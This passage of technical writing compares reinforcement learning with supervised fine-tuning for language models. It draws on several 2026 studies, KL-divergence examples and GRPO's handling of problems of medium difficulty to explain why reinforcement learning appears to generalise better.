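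A simple case shows why this could happen. Suppose a model solves a problem on 30% of attempts. Training that only removes its wrong answers, and keeps the correct ones in their old proportions, moves its distribution by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of

$$\ln \frac{1}{0.3} \approx 1.2$$

Now suppose SFT teaches it to answer as a stronger model does, in a style that it would have produced only once in 1,000 attempts. The divergence is then at least

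$$\ln \frac{1}{0.001} \approx 6.9$$

Both models now solve the problem every time, but the second has changed far more, and a larger change is more likely to damage something else. Reinforcement learning can have this advantage even without an explicit penalty for drifting. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Hou and colleagues used one.

Hou and colleagues' results partly fit the explanation. With one answer per problem, SFT on the reinforcement learning model's answers averaged 38.7, while SFT on answers from the stronger but less similar Qwen3-14B averaged 34.9. Excluding the two MMLU-Pro benchmarks shrinks the difference from 3.8 points to 1.4, so much of it may again reflect whether answers were readable.

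The strongest reply is that a model's own answers are better training data, but that this is not an advantage of the reinforcement learning objective, because SFT can use such answers too. When Hou and colleagues trained a model using SFT on enough answers from a closely related model, it matched reinforcement learning. On this view, the dispute is about where the data come from, and earlier studies used answers from experts or other models for SFT.

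Keeping a model close to its starting point does not by itself ensure that it generalises. Lin and colleagues added penalties to SFT that kept the model close. The penalties helped with new instructions, but less than varied prompts did, and somewhat reduced performance on familiar and harder puzzles. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, the extra passes presumably moved the model further from its starting point, yet they improved its scores in other subjects. Ren and colleagues also point out that many comparisons measure whether a model keeps its old abilities, not whether it gains new ones. A model that has changed very little may do well on tests of its old abilities without having learned anything that transfers.

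According to Hou and colleagues' summary, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the advantage in models that handle images to reinforcement learning's automatic preference for problems of medium difficulty. The algorithm GRPO, which Hou and colleagues used, compares each rollout's reward with the average for the same problem, so a model learns nothing from a problem if all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail. A problem that the model solves half the time gives a mixed result in 99% of groups of eight, but one that it solves 1% or 99% of the time does so in only 8%. SFT treats every example alike unless someone filters the data. When Hou and colleagues dropped the problems that reinforcement learning had never solved, SFT generalised better despite having fewer examples.

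Supervised fine-tuning of the pretrained model on its own correct answers, collected before any reinforcement learning, would help settle the dispute if it used the same problems and number of rollouts as the reinforcement learning run. If the fine-tuned model generalised as well as the one trained with reinforcement learning, developers could get the benefit without reinforcement learning. If it generalised less well, the likely reason would be that the model improves during reinforcement learning and can then learn from solutions it couldn't have written at the start.
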